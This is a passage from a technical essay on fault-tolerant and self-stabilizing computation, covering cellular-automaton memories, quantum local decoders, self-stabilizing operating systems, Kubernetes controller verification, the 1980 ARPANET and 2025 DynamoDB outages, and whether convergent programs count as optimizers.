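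The calculation assumes that the three inputs fail independently, which is hard to guarantee in a real circuit. Von Neumann's proof that a version of the construction works for any circuit requires ε to be below 0.0073. Even then, each extra layer of the circuit triples the number of parts, and he called the method impractical.

His second method carries each bit on a bundle of many wires and treats it as a 1 if nearly all the wires carry a 1. At intervals, a "restoring organ" shuffles the wires and replaces each wire's value with the majority value of three wires. The shuffling keeps the three inputs to each vote approximately independent. If the voting parts work, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong comes out with 2.8% wrong. Because a message no longer depends on one final part, a thick enough bundle can make the chance of a wrong message as small as one likes, even with faulty parts.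 Peter Gács (2023) writes in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that protecting a circuit of *N* parts this way takes on the order of *N* log *N* parts.

The shuffling requires wires between arbitrary points in the bundle. In a large memory those wires would be long, so mathematicians asked whether a cell could keep its bit using only its neighbors' values.

### Toom's rule

Suppose every cell in a large grid should hold the same bit, and all the cells update together. The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority of itself and its four neighbors, can't remove a square of 1s surrounded by 0s. A cell at the corner of the square has two neighbors inside it, so with its own vote, three of the five votes are 1s.

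Unbiased random errors shrink the island slowly. Gács reports that an island of width *n* takes about *n*² steps to disappear and shrinks at an average speed of about 1/*n*. If errors produce 1s slightly more often than 0s, they push the island's edge outward at a constant speed. If the island is large enough, this speed exceeds the shrinking speed and the island grows.

Andrei Toom found rules that avoid the problem. In the best known, each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbor and its eastern neighbor. Any finite island of 1s fits inside a right triangle with its square corner at the bottom left. Three observations show that the triangle shrinks:

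- A cell on the sloping edge has its northern and eastern neighbors outside the triangle. Both are 0, so the cell becomes 0.
- A cell to the left of the triangle is 0, and so is its northern neighbor, so it stays 0.
- A cell below the triangle is 0, and so is its eastern neighbor, so it stays 0.

The sloping edge moves inward by one diagonal at every step while the other two edges stay where they are, so the number of diagonals is a variant function. A square of 10 by 10 cells, which would never change under the five-cell majority rule, lies on 19 diagonals and disappears in 19 steps. Islands of 0s surrounded by 1s shrink in the same way because the rule is symmetric between 0 and 1.

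This argument assumes that errors have stopped. Toom proved the much harder result that the rule keeps its bit while errors continue, if they are rare enough. On an infinite grid that starts with all 0s, the chance of finding a 1 in any given cell stays small forever, even if every error produces a 1. Biased errors make islands shrink more slowly, but the speed does not depend on an island's size. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives a simplified proof. The proofs give poor estimates of how much noise the rule tolerates, but simulations suggest it tolerates an error probability of up to about 0.06 per cell and step.

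On a finite grid, errors eventually flip the whole memory, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's size. If opposite edges of the grid join, a horizontal band of 1s that wraps around the grid also never shrinks, because each cell and its eastern neighbor have the same value and so form a majority regardless of the cell to the north. The basins of "all 0" and "all 1" therefore do not cover every state.

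### Which local rules work

Toom also found a geometric test for whether a rule erases every finite island of 1s. It applies to rules in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. One draws the smallest convex shape around each set of input cells that forces the output to be 0 whenever all the cells in the set are 0. The rule erases every finite island exactly when no point lies in all the shapes.

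For Toom's rule, any two of the three cells can force a 0, so the smallest shapes are the three sides of a triangle, which have no point in common. For the five-cell majority rule, any three cells can force a 0. Any three include either the center or two cells on opposite sides of it, so the center lies in every shape and the rule fails the test.

*Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) proves a general version of this for majority votes. When all cells update together, such a vote makes a robust memory if and only if the set of voting cells looks different after a half-turn. Most shapes therefore work, not just Toom's triangle. The paper also found stranger memories that preserve information only in the presence of noise.

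*Squeezing codes* (2025) describes rules that need no majority vote. One of them, the R rule, alternates two updates. In the first, a cell becomes 1 if it or either horizontal neighbor is 1. In the second, it becomes 0 if it or either vertical neighbor is 0. An island of 1s gets wider in the first update and loses its top and bottom rows in the second, so an island five rows high disappears after three rounds. An island of 0s gets taller and narrower until it disappears.

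These rules rely on all cells alternating in step. In simulations, some squeezing rules lost their memory when cells updated at random times. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) proved that the R rule still works if the two kinds of update occur at similar enough rates.

Their proof starts with a row of 1s directly below a row of 0s. Vertical updates turn its cells to 0, while horizontal updates spread the remaining 1s sideways. This resembles an infection with recovery, which is known to die out along a line if it spreads at less than about 1.649 times the recovery rate. The row then clears and exposes the next one, so the island erodes row by row. The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged gives a limit on the other side, so the R rule keeps either value if the ratio of horizontal to vertical updates is between about 0.61 and 1.65. The R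 rule fails in three dimensions, but Chakraborty and Lee introduce another rule that works in both two and three.

### Memory on a line

On a line of cells, geometry does not help correct errors. The two sides of a boundary between a stretch of 0s and a stretch of 1s look the same, so a local rule cannot identify which stretch is the error. Under a majority vote of three, noise moves each boundary back and forth at random, and new islands appear faster than old ones close. Lawrence Gray proved that every rule of this general type, with two states and nearest-neighbor interactions, eventually loses the stored information. Many researchers came to believe that all noisy one-dimensional arrays do the same, which they called the positive rates conjecture.

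Gács (1986) disproved it with an array whose cells organize themselves into blocks, called colonies. Each colony simulates one cell of a similar array, with error correction built in. The simulated cells also form colonies, which simulate a third array, and so on. A simulated cell fails only if at least two separate bursts of errors hit its colony close together. If the physical cells fail with probability ε, the first simulated cells therefore fail with probability roughly ε², and the next with roughly ε⁴. The highest levels hardly ever fail, so they can hold the stored information and use it to correct the levels below.

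Keeping the colonies intact is harder than keeping the data. Each cell stores its address in the colony and its stage in the colony's work cycle, and errors can corrupt both. In Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, a cell that conflicts with its neighbors becomes vacant, and its neighbors then refill it. A burst of errors might also destroy two colonies and leave a complete one halfway between their positions. No cell inside the misplaced colony can detect anything wrong, so the rules must allow for such colonies and deal with them at a higher level. Gács builds the simulation's program into the update rule instead of storing it in the cells, so a fault that changes only the cells' states cannot damage the program.

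For a ring of *N* cells, he proved that a stored symbol is wrong at time *t* with probability at most

*d*ε + *t* · ε^*h*(*N*), where *h*(*N*) = *N*^(*c*/log log *N*),

and *c* and *d* are constants. The first term is the effect of recent errors and does not grow. The second becomes important only when *t* approaches (1/ε)^*h*(*N*), which increases very quickly with the length of the ring. The later construction also works when the cells update at random times, and it can build its hierarchy from a starting state in which all the cells are identical.

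The construction is complex. Its cells need an enormous number of states, and the paper is well over a hundred pages long. Gács wrote in 2023 that finding a simpler example was still an open challenge.

### Local rules for quantum memories

Quantum computers have revived interest in such rules because qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) have errors far more often than bits in ordinary memory. Reading a qubit directly can destroy what it stores, so a decoder has to work from parity checks alone. Hamming's decoder also works this way, using three parity checks to identify which bit to flip without revealing the data.

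The toric code, a standard example, has qubits on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides join to form a torus. For one of the two kinds of quantum error, each check covers the four edges that meet at a point. A chain of flipped edges leaves a failed check, or defect, at each end. The decoder joins defects in pairs by flipping the edges between them, which always restores the checks. The stored information survives if the errors and corrections together form loops that do not wrap around the torus. As with Hamming's code, the decoder can easily reach some valid state, but it has to pair the right defects to reach the stored one.

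Most decoders send all the check results to one ordinary computer, which has to keep up with new errors. A local decoder instead gives each point on the grid a small processor that communicates only with its neighbors. The direct quantum version of Toom's rule needs four dimensions, so researchers have looked for other rules that work in two.

- In Paletta (2026), *Local decoder for the toric code via signal exchange*, defects attract one another by sending out signals. Faster "anti-signals" later erase the old signals so they cannot mislead the decoder.
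- SCALA, from Winter, Guedes and Müller (2026), *High-performance cellular automaton decoders for quantum repetition and toric code*, also uses signals, but clears them with a reset of the whole grid at set times.
- In Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake (2026), *Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes*, the defects in each cluster move left and down until they meet at its bottom-left corner. Like Toom's rule, this works because every cell uses the same preferred direction.

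A decoder's threshold is the error rate below which a larger code stores information more reliably. It depends heavily on whether errors stop before decoding starts or continue during decoding while some checks also give wrong results.

| Decoder | Threshold if errors stop | Threshold if errors continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington's hierarchical rule, in simulations by Winter and colleagues | 4.5% | |
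| SCALA | 7.4% | Apparently none |
| Paletta | | 0.68% |
| Selub and colleagues | Above zero (proved) | 1.1% |

*Fast offline decoding with local message-passing automata* (2025) reports a threshold of 7.3% for another local rule when errors stop, compared with a best possible threshold of about 11% for any decoder. Restricting the decoder to local communication therefore lowers the threshold by about a third in this case.

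Continuing errors are much harder to correct. SCALA still suppressed them well at the sizes Winter and colleagues simulated, but the error rate below which larger codes did better kept falling as the codes grew. In a one-dimensional version, they traced this to new defects, whose signals interfere with those of older ones. The best earlier hierarchical scheme had a threshold of about 0.13% under continuing errors, a fifth of Paletta's figure. Paletta's rule needs only 24 bits of memory at each point for codes up to about 30 points across.

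### When the control is noisy too

The figures from Paletta and from Selub and colleagues assume that the small processors never fail, as we assumed of the scrubbed memory's correcting parts before allowing them to make mistakes. Winter and colleagues tested noisy signals and found that SCALA still worked, with somewhat more errors, but Harrington's rule broke down because a false signal could set off a long chain of wrong corrections.

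Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi (2026), in *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions*, proved that a two-dimensional quantum memory can work even when every part of it is noisy. Each site stores its position in a block and its place in the correction cycle. If these values are wrong, the site performs the wrong operation, so it compares them with those of its northern and eastern neighbors and takes a majority, as in Toom's rule. The blocks then simulate larger sites that follow the same rule, as in Gács's hierarchy. Below some positive noise level, the memory's lifetime grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

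Douglas and Mghirbi (2026), in *Undecidable quantum storage*, built on Gács's array to obtain a one-dimensional version. A ring whose control parts are all noisy can keep a qubit for a time proportional to the ring's length, if its hierarchy is already in place at the start. The noise has to be astronomically low, so the result shows that such storage is possible but does not provide a practical design.

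They also constructed a ring that can lose its qubit sooner when there is less noise. The pattern of errors at each cell depends on the noise rate, and this pattern determines the input to a computer program that the ring simulates. If the program halts, the ring erases its qubit. As the noise rate falls toward zero, it passes through infinitely many ranges in which longer rings store the qubit for longer, and infinitely many in which every ring loses it within a time that does not depend on the ring's length. No algorithm can determine from the noise rate which kind of range it is in, because that would solve the halting problem.

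## What has to stay intact: program, inputs and hardware

Every guarantee of recovery covers errors in some parts of a system and assumes that the other parts stay intact. Gács's array, for example, recovers from errors in any of its cells, but his proof assumes that the rule for updating the cells never changes.

| System | What faults may change | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method for √2 | The estimate, if it stays positive | The number 2 and the code |
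| Self-stabilizing conjugate gradient | The estimate, residual and direction | *A*, *b*, the correction step and the counter that triggers it |
| Dijkstra's ring | Every machine's number | The rules, the connections and the choice of machine 0 |
| Scrubbed memory | One bit of each word between passes | The decoder |
| Gács's array | The state of any cell | The update rule |

Designers usually justify the assumption that faults don't change the code by storing the code in read-only memory, which a running program can't overwrite. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics add that the hardware must not change either, and that the connections must work properly once the faults stop. They also warn that a single flipped bit might still make a machine stop running the algorithm.

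### A fault in the program

Newton's method for √2 can run as a loop of four instructions:

1. Divide 2 by the estimate.
2. Add the estimate.
3. Halve the result.
4. Store it as the new estimate and return to instruction 1.

The processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register called the program counter. Read-only memory does not protect this register. If a fault makes the program skip instruction 3 when the estimate is close to √2, it stores about 2.83 instead of 1.41, and the next few passes correct the error. But if the fault sends the program counter outside the loop, the processor starts executing other code, or even treats data as instructions. It may never return to the loop, and errors in the estimate are not corrected until it does.

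A fault in the code itself can be just as bad. If instruction 2 subtracted 2/*x* from *x* instead of adding the two, the update would become (*x* − 2/*x*)/2, which is Newton's method for *x*² = −2. That equation has no real solution, so a run from 1 goes to −0.5, 1.75, 0.30, −3.14 and −1.25 and never converges. The two complex solutions lie on either side of the real line, which is the border between their basins.

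The constant 2 is also vulnerable if it is stored in ordinary memory. The table compares flipping each bit of the constant, one at a time, with doing the same to an estimate that has settled at √2. Both are 64-bit floating-point numbers.

| Eventual result | Flips in the estimate | Flips in the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10⁻⁹ of √2 | 62 | 23 |
| The square root of a noticeably different positive number | 0 | 39 |
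| Some other failure | 2 | 2 |

Only two flips in the estimate do lasting damage. One changes the sign, which leads to −√2, and the other produces NaN. In the constant, only flips in the last 23 digits are harmless, because they change its value too little to matter. Flipping the constant's sign gives the wandering update above, and flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into 0, which leaves the halving program. The loop rewrites the estimate on every pass but never rewrites the constant, so an error in the constant is permanent.

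### Why a self-stabilizing program cannot stop

The notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics also prove that a self-stabilizing algorithm can never terminate, unless each machine has a single output that is always correct. A machine terminates when it enters a state it will never leave, regardless of its inputs or what its neighbors do.

Suppose a machine should output *a* in one situation and *b* in another. In the first situation, the algorithm runs until the machine terminates with output *a*. If a fault puts the machine into that same final state in the second situation, it will output *a* forever, because it has terminated. The correct output there is *b*, so the algorithm is not self-stabilizing.

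For example, among algorithms that give neighboring machines different colors, the only self-stabilizing ones that terminate assign every machine a fixed color of its own, such as its serial number.

The lemma applies to any numerical program that halts and whose answer depends on its input. For example, a program that computes the square root of an input *c* stops with the answer 1.414 when *c* is 2. If *c* is 9 and a fault puts the program into that same final state, it returns 1.414 instead of 3. A better halting test can't prevent this, because the fault can move the program counter past the test. Checking that the square of the answer is close to *c* just before returning it only shortens the time in which a fault can cause a wrong answer.

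Flint's program computes only √2, so the same output is always correct. Even so, it could stop safely only if it stored the answer where faults couldn't change it, for instance as a constant in its code, and then it wouldn't need to compute anything.

The lemma assumes that faults don't change the inputs. The notes suggest keeping the inputs in protected registers, or accepting that if a fault changes an input, the output should change to match. According to the notes, a single round of consensus, in which machines must agree on one of their input values, can't be self-stabilizing in the usual sense, because faults could alter every machine's record of what the inputs were.

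A program that halts can often be turned into one that recovers by making it repeat its work forever. The notes give a construction that does this for any deterministic algorithm that takes a fixed number of rounds, *R*. Awerbuch and others introduced it in 1991. Each machine stores a separate result for every round and continually recomputes each one from the results of the round before. The first round depends only on the inputs, so its results are correct soon after the faults stop. The second round's results then become correct, and so on, until the final output is correct after *R* rounds.

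For √2, the construction stores five estimates, *x*₁ to *x*₅. It continually recomputes *x*₁ from a starting value of 1 written in the code, *x*₂ from *x*₁, and so on up to *x*₅, which is accurate to the limits of 64-bit arithmetic. Even if a fault fills all five with negative numbers or NaN, they are correct again after five rounds, assuming that dividing by zero produces infinity instead of stopping the program. Unlike the ordinary loop, this version recovers √2 from every possible value of its variables. However, it does five times as much arithmetic per round, never finishes, and still depends on the code, the constants and the program counter.

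### Self-stabilizing processors and operating systems

Shlomi Dolev and colleagues have tried to make the processor and operating system recover too. In *Self-stabilizing microprocessor* (2006), Dolev and Haviv studied soft errors, which are changes to stored values caused by radiation or electrical noise. Such errors matter more as circuits get smaller and use less power. A self-stabilizing processor may start with any values in its registers, but once the errors stop, it returns to its normal cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. One early proposal was a watchdog circuit that resets the processor if it gets stuck in an endless loop in its microcode, the built-in steps that carry out each instruction.

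A working processor may still run a damaged operating system. Dolev and Yagel (2008), in *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems*, describe three remedies:

- Reinstall the whole operating system at regular intervals and restart it.
- Reinstall only its code, and check that its variables satisfy certain conditions.
- Write a very small operating system designed to be self-stabilizing from the start.

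Reinstalling everything is the simplest option, but it discards whatever was in working memory. Keeping the variables avoids that loss, but a corrupted value may still satisfy the conditions. Error-correcting memory has the same problem, because a valid codeword may not be the one that was stored.

*Stabilization enabling technology* describes how to do this with an ordinary processor that is not self-stabilizing. A small external device, the periodic reset monitor, returns the processor to a known state at regular intervals. In a more elaborate version, the operating system does not have to meet strict deadlines. The researchers demonstrated the approach on Intel's XScale processor.

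These layers recover from the bottom up. Until the processor works, it may keep corrupting the operating system's memory. Once the processor works, the operating system recovers from whatever state its memory is in and runs the program, which then recovers from whatever state its own variables are in. The total recovery time is therefore at most the sum of the three separate times, as long as an upper layer can't damage a lower one that has already recovered.

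The lower layers must also not keep a program from recovering by itself. An operating system moves data between fast memory and disk, so it might overwrite a corrected value with an old copy. *Memory management for self-stabilizing operating systems* therefore requires that all copies eventually become consistent and that any program that recovers on its own still does so under the memory manager.

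| Layer | What it restores | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Its variables | Its code and everything below it |
| Operating system | Its own code and data, and the running of programs | A clean copy of its code, a timer and the processor |
| Processor | The instruction cycle | Its circuits and any reset device |

Adding layers makes the trusted part smaller and simpler, but some trusted part always remains. No reset can repair a broken wire.

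### Engines that survive damage

The bit flips in Newton's method fit the observation in *The ground of optimization* that a highly dualistic system may survive damage to the object but not to the engine. The estimate is the object, and it recovers from nearly every flip, but most flips in the constant, which is part of the engine, ruin the answer.

A commenter on Flint's essay considered and rejected the idea of identifying the engine as the part that can't survive damage. A well-built AI system should keep working if one of its servers fails or some of its data become corrupt, and ideally even if its own code contains minor bugs. It would still be the engine because it would still act on the rest of the world. Flint agreed that duality does not reliably show whether a system contains something like an AI. He replied that most AI systems of the time were dualistic because they relied on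 computers that their surroundings hardly disturbed, and that a better design would return to a stable state after damage to its own core.

Self-stabilizing operating systems support the objection. An operating system that reinstalls its own code can survive damage that would disable an ordinary one, yet it is just as easy to distinguish from the data its programs work on. Fragility is therefore common in engines but does not define them. The self-stabilizing system is also still fragile, but in different parts, because it now depends on the clean copy of its code and the timer.

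A tree keeps a copy of its DNA in every cell, so damage to a few cells hardly affects its growth. Von Neumann's bundles of wires similarly spread each signal over many unreliable parts.

### Changing the target

A fault in a constant can also change what a program converges to. When Newton's method is computing √2 in the 64-bit format, flipping one bit of the 2 turns it into a 3. The program then converges to √3, about 1.732, from every positive estimate, and recovers from later changes to the estimate as well as before. Similarly, Flint describes how flipping a sign in the code of a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley could make it take the ball to the highest point.

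Engineers often want systems that are this easy to retarget. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of computers, lets users specify a desired state, such as three running copies of a database. Programs called controllers repeatedly compare the desired state with the actual one and correct any differences. If a copy fails, a controller starts another. If a user changes the number to five, the same controller starts two more. It would also act on a mistaken edit, because it can't distinguish one from an intended edit.

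A controller should work from whatever state it finds the cluster in. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller with a bug that prevents this. The controller sets up ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs, by creating a network service, then a configuration file, then the servers. The faulty version checks whether the network service exists and, if it does, skips the first two steps. If the controller crashes after creating the service but before creating the configuration file, it finds the service when it restarts and skips the file, so the cluster stays incomplete however often the controller runs.

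Such bugs are common. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) introduced Sieve, a tool that disturbs a controller's view of the cluster and compares what happens with and without the disturbance. This resembles Flint's test of overwriting a variable during a run. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. *Garen* (2026) examined 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and reported that many remain unresolved, and that maintainers often reject fixes that would slow the system or break older software.

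### Proving that a controller reaches its target

Sun and colleagues define a correct controller by a property they call eventually stable reconciliation:

∀*d*. □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*)).

Here *d* describes a desired state, desire(*d*) means that *d* is the current description, and match(*d*) means that the cluster matches *d*. The symbol □ means "now and always afterward", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula therefore means that if the description stops changing at any point, the cluster will eventually match it and keep matching it. These two requirements are close to convergence and closure, except that the target depends on *d*.

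The formula guarantees nothing if users keep changing the description forever, and it sets no time limit. But a controller's actions can't depend on whether the description will change later, so in practice it has to achieve any description that lasts long enough.

The proof lets the controller crash and lose its working memory any number of times, and lets its requests fail, but assumes that these faults eventually stop. It covers every state that earlier runs and faults of these kinds could have produced. This is weaker than Dijkstra's requirement, which also covers states that only arbitrary memory corruption could produce. The proof also assumes that certain other controllers eventually stop changing the same objects, because otherwise they could always update them first.

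Old requests can arrive late. For example, a controller might send a request based on one description and then crash, and a user might change the description before the request arrives. The old request could then undo the controller's newer work, so the researchers had to prove that all such requests eventually leave the network.

They wrote and verified three controllers, for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging program FluentBit. Each took one person about two and a half months and needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. The RabbitMQ and FluentBit controllers ran faster on average than the widely used versions, while the ZooKeeper controller took about twice as long.

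Attempting the proofs exposed bugs that testing had missed, including some in the existing controllers. In the RabbitMQ controller, a naming rule could give two clusters' network services the same name. The controller would then keep changing the shared service to suit each cluster in turn, so neither cluster would stay in its desired state.

The finished controllers passed all 854 tests with random crashes. A further 993 tests of their ordinary functions found one bug, in the ZooKeeper controller. The proof did not rule it out because its description of how ZooKeeper responds to commands left out what happens when ZooKeeper has a faulty configuration. The proof also depends on the model of Kubernetes, the proof checker, the compiler and the operating system being correct.

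### The ARPANET outage of 1980

On October 27, 1980, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981) gives a first-hand account in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. The computers that forwarded the network's traffic, called IMPs, regularly sent one another updates about the delays on their lines. When an IMP received an update newer than the last one it had accepted from the same source, it stored the update and sent it to all its neighbors. It discarded older updates.

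Each update carried a number from 0 to 63, and the numbering restarted at 0 after 63. To allow for this, the IMPs treated the larger of two numbers as later if they differed by at most 32, and the smaller as later if they differed by more. During the outage, updates from IMP 50 were circulating with the numbers 8, 40 and 44.

| Numbers compared | Difference | Treated as later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 40 | 32 | 40 |
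| 40 and 44 | 4 | 44 |
| 44 and 8 | 36 | 8 |

Each of the three was later than one of the others, so the IMPs kept accepting them and passing them on forever. This work used up so much processing time and memory that the IMPs could no longer check their lines, so they declared the lines down.

In binary, the three numbers are 001000, 101000 and 101100. Rosen concluded that there had probably been only one update, number 44, and that a faulty IMP had dropped one bit of its number and then another. Checksums protected the updates while they traveled, but not the tables from which the IMPs rebuilt them for retransmission. The IMPs' hardware could detect dropped bits, but their operators had turned this feature off because it raised too many false alarms and made the machines halt.

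IMP 50 was down during the outage, so it was not sending new updates. Engineers restarted several other IMPs, which ran normally until they rejoined the network and received the same three updates from their neighbors. Restarting all the IMPs at once would have cleared the problem immediately. The network was robust in an unwanted way, because it returned to the bad cycle after a disturbance to any one machine.

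Within an hour, the engineers worked out that they could fix the network by making every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Applying the fix took several more hours because they controlled the IMPs through the network that had failed.

Rosen's permanent fix was to treat the larger number as later only if the difference was less than 32. Under this rule, neither 8 nor 40 is later than the other, which breaks the cycle. Numbers such as 0, 21 and 42 still form a cycle, but a single number losing bits one after another can't produce one. Rosen warned that related problems might still occur, and wanted the IMPs to detect when any process was using too many resources.

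The code stayed intact throughout, and Rosen says the routing program was working correctly. Its designers had tried to ensure that three such updates could never exist together, but gave the network no way to recover if they did.

### The DynamoDB outage of 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database service disrupted many services that depended on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automation that maintained DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that converts names into network addresses.

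One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the system would survive the loss of any one of them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. The failure happened in these steps:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
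2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began deleting plans that were much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in the region with its old one.
5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every network address for the service.

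The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. The Planner and all three Enactors could keep running, but only people could repair the records. Having three Enactors protected against the loss of one, but also allowed two to interfere with each other.

Sun and colleagues had to rule out this problem of late instructions in their proof. The DynamoDB system could not have satisfied eventually stable reconciliation, because it could reach a state from which no new plan would ever take effect.

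The disruption continued after the records were restored. Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual computers. Its managers must regularly renew a lease on each physical server before that server can host new virtual computers. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the managers had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The managers could make no progress until engineers limited new work and restarted some of them to clear the queues.

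| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., October 19 | DynamoDB's address disappears from DNS |
| 12:38 a.m., October 20 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the DNS records, and the managers start renewing leases |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | All the leases are back, but a backlog delays network settings for new virtual computers |
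| 10:36 a.m. | The network delays end |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 fully recovers |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends |

The network delays also disrupted the automatic system that checks the health of Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. The system was using new virtual computers whose network settings had not arrived, so its checks alternately failed and passed, and it kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off part of this automation, which returned the equipment to service. AWS also turned off the DynamoDB Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

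## Algorithms that optimize without converging and converge without optimizing

Optimizing ordinarily means finding the best option, or at least a good one, by some standard. Flint's definition contains no such standard, because it depends only on where a system tends to go. Newton's method optimizes in both senses, since the program finds the right answer and also recovers from most faults, but some very ordinary programs optimize in only one.

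### Solving for the answer in one step

One can minimize 3*x*² − 12*x* + 20 by setting its slope, 6*x* − 12, to zero and solving, which gives *x* = 2. A commenter on Flint's essay asked why a program that does this shouldn't count as an optimizer, even though it makes no initial guess and improves nothing over time. The commenter objected more broadly to the definition involving time. An optimization problem consists of a function and a set of options, neither of which involves time.

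Flint answered in part that direct methods often contain iterative ones. For instance, the quadratic formula needs a square root and some matrix methods need eigenvalues, and programs often compute both by iteration. The commenter replied that the iteration then solves only a subproblem.

The function *x*³/3 − *x*² − *x* has a local minimum at 1 + √2, one of the two points where its slope, *x*² − 2*x* − 1, is zero. A program could find this minimum by computing √2 with Newton's method and then adding 1. If a fault changes the estimate of √2 to another positive number during the loop, the loop corrects it. But if a fault changes the stored 1 to a 5, the program returns about 6.41. The commenter thought this distinction might matter for AI, because a system could use iterative optimizers on parts of a problem and combine their results in some other way. Aligning each optimizer might then not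 align the whole system.

Other direct methods contain no iteration. Solving 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 6 and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 0, the equations from the section on linear solvers, amounts to minimizing a function. Elimination subtracts half of the first equation from the second, which leaves 1.5*x*₂ = −3, so *x*₂ = −2 and *x*₁ = 4. If a fault changes the −3 to 3, the program returns (2, 2), because no later step goes back to the original equations. (Iteration doesn't guarantee recovery either, since conjugate gradient can also finish with a wrong answer after one fault.)

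In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says that a feed-forward neural network that identifies faces is an AI system but not an optimizing system. Elimination also seems not to be an optimizing system, even though it finds an exact minimum.

The line between direct and iterative methods is thin, however. To minimize *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, where *a* is positive, one can apply Newton's method to the slope. This replaces *x* with

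*x* − (2*ax* + *b*)/(2*a*) = −*b*/(2*a*).

The old *x* cancels, so the direct formula is a single step of Newton's method. A program that applies the formula in an endless loop is a contraction with *q* = 0 and corrects any fault in *x* on the next pass, while one that applies it once and halts does not correct later faults.

Another commenter suggested taking the computer's state when the run begins as the starting point. The single run then leads from many states to one answer, because the earlier value of *x* doesn't matter. But a fault after the last instruction is still permanent. Flint's definition therefore separates the loop from the single run, although both find the same minimum by the same arithmetic.

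### An exhaustive search with a false record

Suppose a program searches the whole numbers from 0 to 9 for the one that minimizes (*x* − 7)² + 3. It tries the numbers in order and stores the best one so far along with its value, replacing both whenever it finds a lower value. The minimum is at *x* = 7, where the value is 3.

After the program tries 4, the stored number is 4 and the stored value is 12. If a fault changes this 12 to 1, none of the remaining numbers has a lower value, so the program returns 4. The table compares this fault with three others.

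| Fault | Number returned |
|---|---|
| After trying 4, the stored value changes from 12 to 1 | 4 |
| After trying 4, the stored value changes from 12 to 1,000 | 7 |
| After trying 7, the stored value changes from 3 to 1,000 | 8 |
| After trying 7, the stored number changes from 7 to 2 | 2 |

Exhaustive search is the most dependable kind of optimization in the ordinary sense, because it finds the best of the ten options for any function, whereas gradient descent can stop at a local minimum and Newton's method can get stuck in a cycle. But exhaustive search has almost no protection against a fault in its own records.

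The false value causes harm because it no longer matches the number stored beside it, much as a fault in conjugate gradient leaves a residual that no longer matches the estimate. The repair is similar too. The program can store only the best number, recompute its value before every comparison, and go through the list repeatedly. If a fault then replaces 7 with 2, the program returns to 7 by the end of the next full pass and keeps it, because no other number has a lower value. The program must also bring a corrupted list position back into range. The repaired search fits Flint's definition, but it evaluates the function twice as often and never stops.

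### Convergence without an evident objective

Dijkstra's token ring converges, but its rules don't score the ring's state. A program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0 is a simpler example. It recovers from any fault in that variable in one step, but few people would call it an optimizer. One commenter on Flint's essay asked whether a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from nearly any starting distribution, counts as an optimizer.

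The absence of an objective from the rules doesn't settle the matter, though. Consider the update

*y* ← *y*(1.5 − *y*²).

Starting from 1, the iteration gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.693 and 0.707, and it converges to 1/√2. It is Newton's method for the equation 1/*y*² = 2, so it reduces the difference between 1/*y*² and 2, but the formula doesn't contain this difference. Flint's program for √2 computes its objective, (*x*² − 2)², on every pass, but the update uses only the slope, so deleting the line that computes the objective would leave the estimates unchanged.

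The ring and the zeroing program also have objectives that nobody wrote down, but so does every finite deterministic system that converges.

### An objective for every convergent system

Suppose a system has finitely many states and an update rule *f*, and its target set satisfies closure and convergence. For each state *x* in the basin, let *h*(*x*) be the number of steps the system takes to reach the target set from *x*. Outside the target set,

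*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) − 1,

because taking one step leaves one fewer to take. Inside it, *h* is 0 and stays there. The system therefore lowers *h* at every step until *h* can go no lower, which makes *h* an objective that the system minimizes perfectly.

This makes *h* a variant function, and any system with a variant function must converge. Saying that a system has an objective of this kind is therefore just saying that it converges. For the token ring, where a scheduler chooses the moves, the earlier variant function *V* serves as such an objective until the ring recovers.

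For example, suppose a program repeatedly doubles a number from 0 to 15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 5, the number goes to 10, 4, 8 and 0, and then stays at 0. It rises and falls, but the number of steps left to reach 0 drops by one each time, from 4 to 0.

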